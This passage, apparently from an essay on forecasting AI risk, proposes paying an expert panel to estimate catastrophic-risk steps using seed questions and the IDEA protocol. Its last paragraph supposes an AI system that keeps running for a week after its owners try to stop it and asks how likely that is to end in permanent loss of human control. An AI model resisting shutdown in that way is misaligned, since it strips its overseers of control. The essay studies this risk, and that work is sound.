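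The work looks manageable. Twenty seed questions, plus ten questions about the future asked under four sets of assumptions, would require 180 numbers, fewer than the glaciologists gave. If 20 experts charged $300 an hour for two eight-hour days, their fees would total $96,000, less than the $138,000 that one critic estimated AI Impacts paid its respondents in 2023.

As with the glaciologists, answers to the seed questions would justify excluding the worst experts but not ranking the rest, who should get equal weight. The experts could then discuss their first answers and revise them in private, as in the IDEA protocol.

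The last step would remain untested, because no seed question closely resembles it. Even if the panel agrees that, by 2030, some AI system will probably keep running for a week after its owners try to stop it, someone still has to judge how likely such an event is to end in a permanent loss of human control. The organisers should publish each expert's answer and reasons for this step separately instead of combining them into a pooled total. If the experts' estimates differed by a factor of two for the measurable steps and a factor of a hundred for the last, a government would at least know to spend its research money on the last step.
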